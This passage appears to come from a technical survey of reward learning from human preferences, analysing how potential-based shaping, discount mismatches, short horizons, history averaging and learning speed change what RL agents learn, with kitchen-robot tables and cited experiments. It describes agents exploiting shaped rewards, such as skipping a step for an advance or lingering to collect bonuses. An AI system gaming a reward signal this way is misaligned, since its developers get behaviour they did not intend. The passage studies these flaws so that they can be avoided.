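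### Discounted training

Choice models often add up rewards without a discount, while the learning algorithm uses one. We can show how this mismatch can cause problems in the kitchen example by starting from the late-credit reward, adding 4 for skipping the rinse, and subtracting 4 from the reward for each of the two actions that can follow.

| Trajectory | Step rewards | Total at γ = 1 | Total at γ = 0.5 |
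|---|---|---|---|
| RC | 0, then 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| RW | 0, then 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NC | 4, then −6 | −2 | 1 |
| NW | 4, then −4 | 0 | 2 |

Without a discount, the totals equal the original returns, so no comparison changes. At γ = 0.5, the robot receives the full 4 but only half of the deduction. It therefore skips the rinse and waits, which gives a true return of 0 instead of 1.

Skalse and colleagues define potential shaping relative to one particular discount. If a potential Φ cancels without a discount and the agent trains with discount γ, each trajectory's total changes by

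−k + (1 − γ) [Φ(h₁) + γ Φ(h₂) + … + γᴴ⁻² Φ(hₕ₋₁)],

where the subscript ₕ again stands for the horizon. The agent therefore earns something like interest on its advances. If the choice model has its own discount γ′, the factor 1 − γ becomes γ′ − γ, which is zero when the two discounts agree.

How much this matters depends on the size of the advance and how long the agent holds it. In the kitchen, an advance for skipping the rinse must exceed γ/(1 − γ) to change the best route. This threshold is 1 at γ = 0.5 and 99 at γ = 0.99. The earlier smooth split, with 0.25 for rinsing and 0.75 for then chopping, still leads to RC at γ = 0.5. A discount close to 1 offers less protection in long episodes. At γ = 0.99, an agent keeps 1% of an advance that it repays one step later, but 63% of one that it repays after 100 steps.

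If all episodes have the same length, putting the whole return on the last step avoids the problem, because the discount then multiplies every return by the same factor. Dividing the reward at step t by γᵗ also avoids it, because the discounted total then equals the undiscounted one. But at γ = 0.99, this multiplies a reward 1,000 steps into an episode by about 23,000.

Dropping the discount can also make learning by small adjustments difficult, because a very small change in the policy can cause a jump in its value. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) describes a task that never ends, in which staying in one state is worth 0 but any policy with even a tiny chance of leaving is worth −1. Such jumps cannot occur with a discount or in episodes of fixed length.

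*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) adds a discount factor of 0.999 for a similar reason. With a badly learned reward, its simulated delivery van could avoid ending the episode forever, which would give a return of minus infinity. The discount keeps returns finite and hardly affects good policies.

*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) separately analyses how a mismatch in discount affects performance. It adds a discount to direct preference optimisation but evaluates the resulting policy without one. It splits that policy's shortfall from the best policy into terms for the difference in discount and terms for the difference between the policies.

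### Short horizons

An agent that plans only one step ahead compares a reward of 4 for skipping the rinse with 0 for rinsing, so it skips. The deduction comes later, when the agent can no longer change that choice. An agent also skips the rinse if its training episodes stop after the first step, because it never receives the deduction.

More generally, an agent that looks m steps ahead without a discount counts an extra Φ(hₜ₊ₘ) − Φ(hₜ) in its total reward. Φ(hₜ) is the same whatever the agent does next, so Φ(hₜ₊ₘ) acts as an estimate of all the reward after those m steps. A good estimate helps the agent choose better actions, which is why a robot that looks one step ahead rinses under the early-credit reward.

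*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* proves a general version of this. If the best available reward in every state is 0, taking the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal, whatever the discount. The best policy's advantages have this property. At each step in the kitchen, the better action earns 0 and the other earns less. Computing these advantages normally requires the best policy, which training is meant to find. But if people choose the clip with less regret, a model fitted as if they were comparing sums of rewards learns the advantages automatically.

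The paper uses this result to reinterpret the training of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Sparrow. Developers trained each reply for its own score and ignored the rest of the conversation, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. The paper points out that when labellers compare single replies, the discount factor has no effect on the learned reward, although it can change which policy is best. Ignoring the rest of the conversation does no harm if the scores are really advantages, but it can if they are rewards.

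Practical limits on episode length cause a milder version of the problem. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, study tasks that could run forever but that training stops after H steps without resetting the potential to zero. They prove that the best policy of the endless task survives if H is greater than

log_γ [gap / (Φmax + rmax/(1 − γ))],

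where the gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best policies, and the potential and rewards lie between 0 and Φmax and rmax. With γ = 0.99, a gap of 1, Φmax = 10 and rmax = 1, H has to be at least 468 steps. A smaller gap requires longer episodes.

### Forgetting the history

The guarantee still holds for policies that depend only on the current state. Such a policy's expected return is an average of its trajectories' returns, so all return-equivalent rewards rank these policies the same way.

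An invisible change can alter what the agent learns when the reward no longer depends on history. Suppose an engineer averages the learned rewards over histories and stores one number for each action at each step, and the robot has rinsed in half of the data. With the advance for skipping, chopping gets (1 − 6)/2 = −2.5 and waiting gets (0 − 4)/2 = −2. The next table shows each trajectory's total using the stored numbers, then repeats the calculation with the advance of 4 moved to rinsing.

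| Trajectory | True return | Total with 4 advanced for skipping | Total with 4 advanced for rinsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC | 1 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| RW | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| NC | −2 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| NW | 0 | 2 | −2 |

One robot learns to skip the rinse and then wait, and the other learns to rinse and then wait. Neither finds RC, although both original rewards agree with every comparison.

The first error is that averaging mixes clean and dirty vegetables, which makes waiting look 0.5 better than chopping, whatever the potential. The second is that the potential decides the first step, because after averaging the deduction is no longer matched to the histories that received the advance. If 80% of the runs in the data begin with a rinse, chopping looks better than waiting. The advance for rinsing then leads the agent to RC, the best trajectory, and the advance for skipping leads it to NC, the worst.

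By contrast, an invisible change cannot affect a memoryless reward fitted directly to the comparisons, because the fit depends only on the choice probabilities. Such a fit can still give the wrong returns.

An agent can make a similar mistake even if it receives the full history-dependent reward. Q-learning updates its estimate of each Q-value using the reward received plus the best estimate for the next state. If the robot's state at the chopping board does not record the rinse, both histories share the same two estimates.

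Suppose the robot starts from the averages above and learns from its own runs. With the advance for skipping, it skips and waits until its estimate for waiting falls to −4. Skipping then seems worth 4 − 4 = 0 and rinsing 0 − 4 = −4, so the robot stays with NW. With the advance for rinsing, it first rinses and waits, but soon learns that after a rinse, chopping gives a reward of −3 and waiting gives −4, so it switches to RC. A learner that judged the first step by complete totals would not depend on the potential in this way, because the advance and the deduction would cancel before it took any average.

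### Learning speed

Even an agent with the right objective and a full memory may not reach the best policy in the time available. Bahrpeyma stresses that a guarantee about optimal policies does not cover how quickly or by what path an agent learns.

One reason is that a Q-learner with a shaped reward behaves like one with the original reward whose initial estimates equal the potential, as Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003). According to Bahrpeyma, this equivalence requires that the agent choose actions based only on differences between estimates, and it may fail for neural networks.

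In the kitchen, an advance of 4 for skipping the rinse is equivalent to starting with an estimate of 4 for each of the two actions that can follow. If each visit moves an estimate a tenth of the way to the observed reward, the robot needs 21 visits before both estimates fall below 1, the return from rinsing and chopping.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that a change that is harmless in theory can strongly affect learning. They added a constant to the potential everywhere except at the end of the episode, which shifts all returns equally. A Q-learner had to cross a square grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and a potential based on the distance to it. They tried initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1, and ran each combination of estimate and constant five times. Only the constant that offset the initial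 estimate led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

Similar effects appeared in experiments with neural networks, which averaged ten runs for each constant. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the agent succeeded reliably with only two of the constants tested.

When the grid task gave a reward of −1 per step instead of a reward for reaching the goal, even the recommended constant had mixed results. With initial estimates of 0 and a discount of 0.95, the constant lowers the potential by 20, so the agent receives an extra 20 when an episode ends, wherever it is. Training episodes lasted at most 250 steps, and some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had run out of time. Their state did not include the step number, so they associated the extra reward with the place instead of the time limit.

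Potentials also affect how noisy learning is. Policy-gradient methods use sampled runs to estimate how to adjust the probability of each action. Suppose the kitchen robot has rinsed and now chops or waits with equal probability. A standard estimate of how strongly to favour chopping is half of the remaining reward if it chops, and minus half if it waits. If the robot received an advance of u for rinsing, the two possible estimates are (1 − u)/2 and u/2, which average 0.25 for any u.

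| Advance for the rinse | Estimate if it chops | Estimate if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | −49.5 | 50 |

An advance of 0.5, the expected return after a rinse, removes all the noise. With an advance of 100, the robot would need about 40,000 runs to reduce the typical error in the average to 0.25, the size of the signal. Canonaco and colleagues prove more generally that in policy-gradient methods, a potential is equivalent to a baseline, a number subtracted from the value estimates to reduce their variance.

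### Experiments with shaped rewards

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tested several rewards that share the same best policies. They used DoorKey, a small grid world where an agent finds a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. The task's only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. They added a bonus for visiting places the agent had rarely visited in the same episode, then took each bonus back after one step, after ten steps, or at the end of the episode. In half of the versions, they first subtracted the average of past bonuses. The agent used a network with memory and trained for 10 million steps.

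These are the average episode lengths at the end of training in one of the three settings tested, with a discount of 0.995. Shorter is better, and episodes last at most 640 steps.

| When the agent loses the bonus | Raw bonus | Bonus minus its average |
|---|---|---|
| After one step | 634.5 | 36.3 |
| After ten steps | 37.6 | 37.1 |
| At the end of the episode | 635.9 | 51.8 |

Without any bonus, the average was 634.8. In theory, all seven rewards have the same best policies, but three of the agents learned to reach the goal efficiently, one was slower, and three almost never reached it. An agent that kept its bonuses took 60.5 steps because lingering earned it more. Labellers could detect the effect of keeping the bonuses because it alters the totals.

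With a smaller bonus and a discount of 0.99, all the agents learned to reach the goal in 36 or 37 steps, so the shaping mainly affected how fast they learned. The agent without a bonus needed 2.95 million steps to settle, and the one that lost its raw bonus after ten steps needed 1.01 million. Luck may explain some of the differences, because the sixteen copies of the environment that ran in parallel for each reward were not independent training runs.

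The researchers delay the deduction on purpose. The agent then takes longer to discover that the bonuses are worthless in the end, so the bonuses guide its exploration for longer. But a long run of positive bonuses followed by one large deduction can teach the agent that the later parts of an episode are bad. Subtracting the average reduces this effect.

Their second test, Cliff Walking, shows that shaping can also hold an agent back. The agent must walk along a cliff edge to a goal 13 moves away, and it can learn the route without help. The researchers trained Q-learners for 5,000 episodes and repeated each test ten times. The bonus came from random network distillation, which rewards states that a neural network predicts poorly.

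The agent found the best route after about 500 episodes without a bonus, but needed about 4,000 to reach similar rewards with a bonus that it kept. In the final tests, only agents that had no bonus or lost it after one step took the best route in every run. On a longer course with a 52-move route, all the agents' final policies differed by only about one step on average.

Late deductions are much more dangerous in long episodes, because the deduction has to offset the discount and so grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried the same methods in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards. Agents that lost their bonuses at the end of the episode never scored a point, although each version was run only once. Agents that lost the bonus after one step did score, but over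 ten runs of each version they did significantly worse than agents that kept it.

A useful potential can be learned from choices instead of designed by hand. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* fitted a reward to 100,000 simulated choices based on regret and trained Q-learners on it in 100 environments. These Q-learners learned significantly faster than those trained on the true reward, because the fitted reward already indicated which actions were good.

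### Which ambiguities matter

The table shows whether each kind of ambiguity can change the policy that training aims for. Except where noted, the agent maximises the expected total reward over complete episodes.

| What can change | Do comparisons reveal it? | Can it change the best policy? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant added to all returns | No | No | Holds in any environment |
| A history potential that is zero at the end and equal at all starts | No | No | Labellers and agent use the same discount |
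| The same potential, with another discount or a short horizon | No | Yes | The agent does not feel the full deduction |
| The same potential, with rewards averaged over histories | No | Yes | The averages separate advances from deductions |
| One constant per step | No | No | All episodes have the same length |
| A potential that differs between endings | Yes | Yes | The agent can influence how the episode ends |
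| A constant for each starting state or prompt | Only across starts | No | The agent does not choose the start |
| A constant for each separate part of the comparison graph | No | Yes | The agent can influence which part it lands in |
| A constant for each episode length | Only across lengths | Yes | The agent can influence the length |
| The return of a trajectory nobody compared | No | Yes | The agent can produce that trajectory |
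| Return changes that average to zero under labellers' beliefs | No | Yes | Labellers miss part of what happens |
| What labellers assume happened before or after a clip | No | Yes | The analyst models their assumptions wrongly |
| Weights on features that always change together | No | No | The features stay linked after training |
| The balance between rewards and attention weights | No | Yes | The agent trains without the weights |
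| The division of value among several objectives | Not fully | No | The agent maximises their sum |
| The scale of returns | Only if β is known | No | There is no penalty for leaving a reference policy |
| The sign of the scale | No | Yes | Labellers may usually pick the worse trajectory |
| An increasing transformation of returns | Not if labellers never err | Yes | Outcomes are random |
| Reward changes that cancel over random outcomes | Yes | No | The probabilities of the outcomes stay the same |
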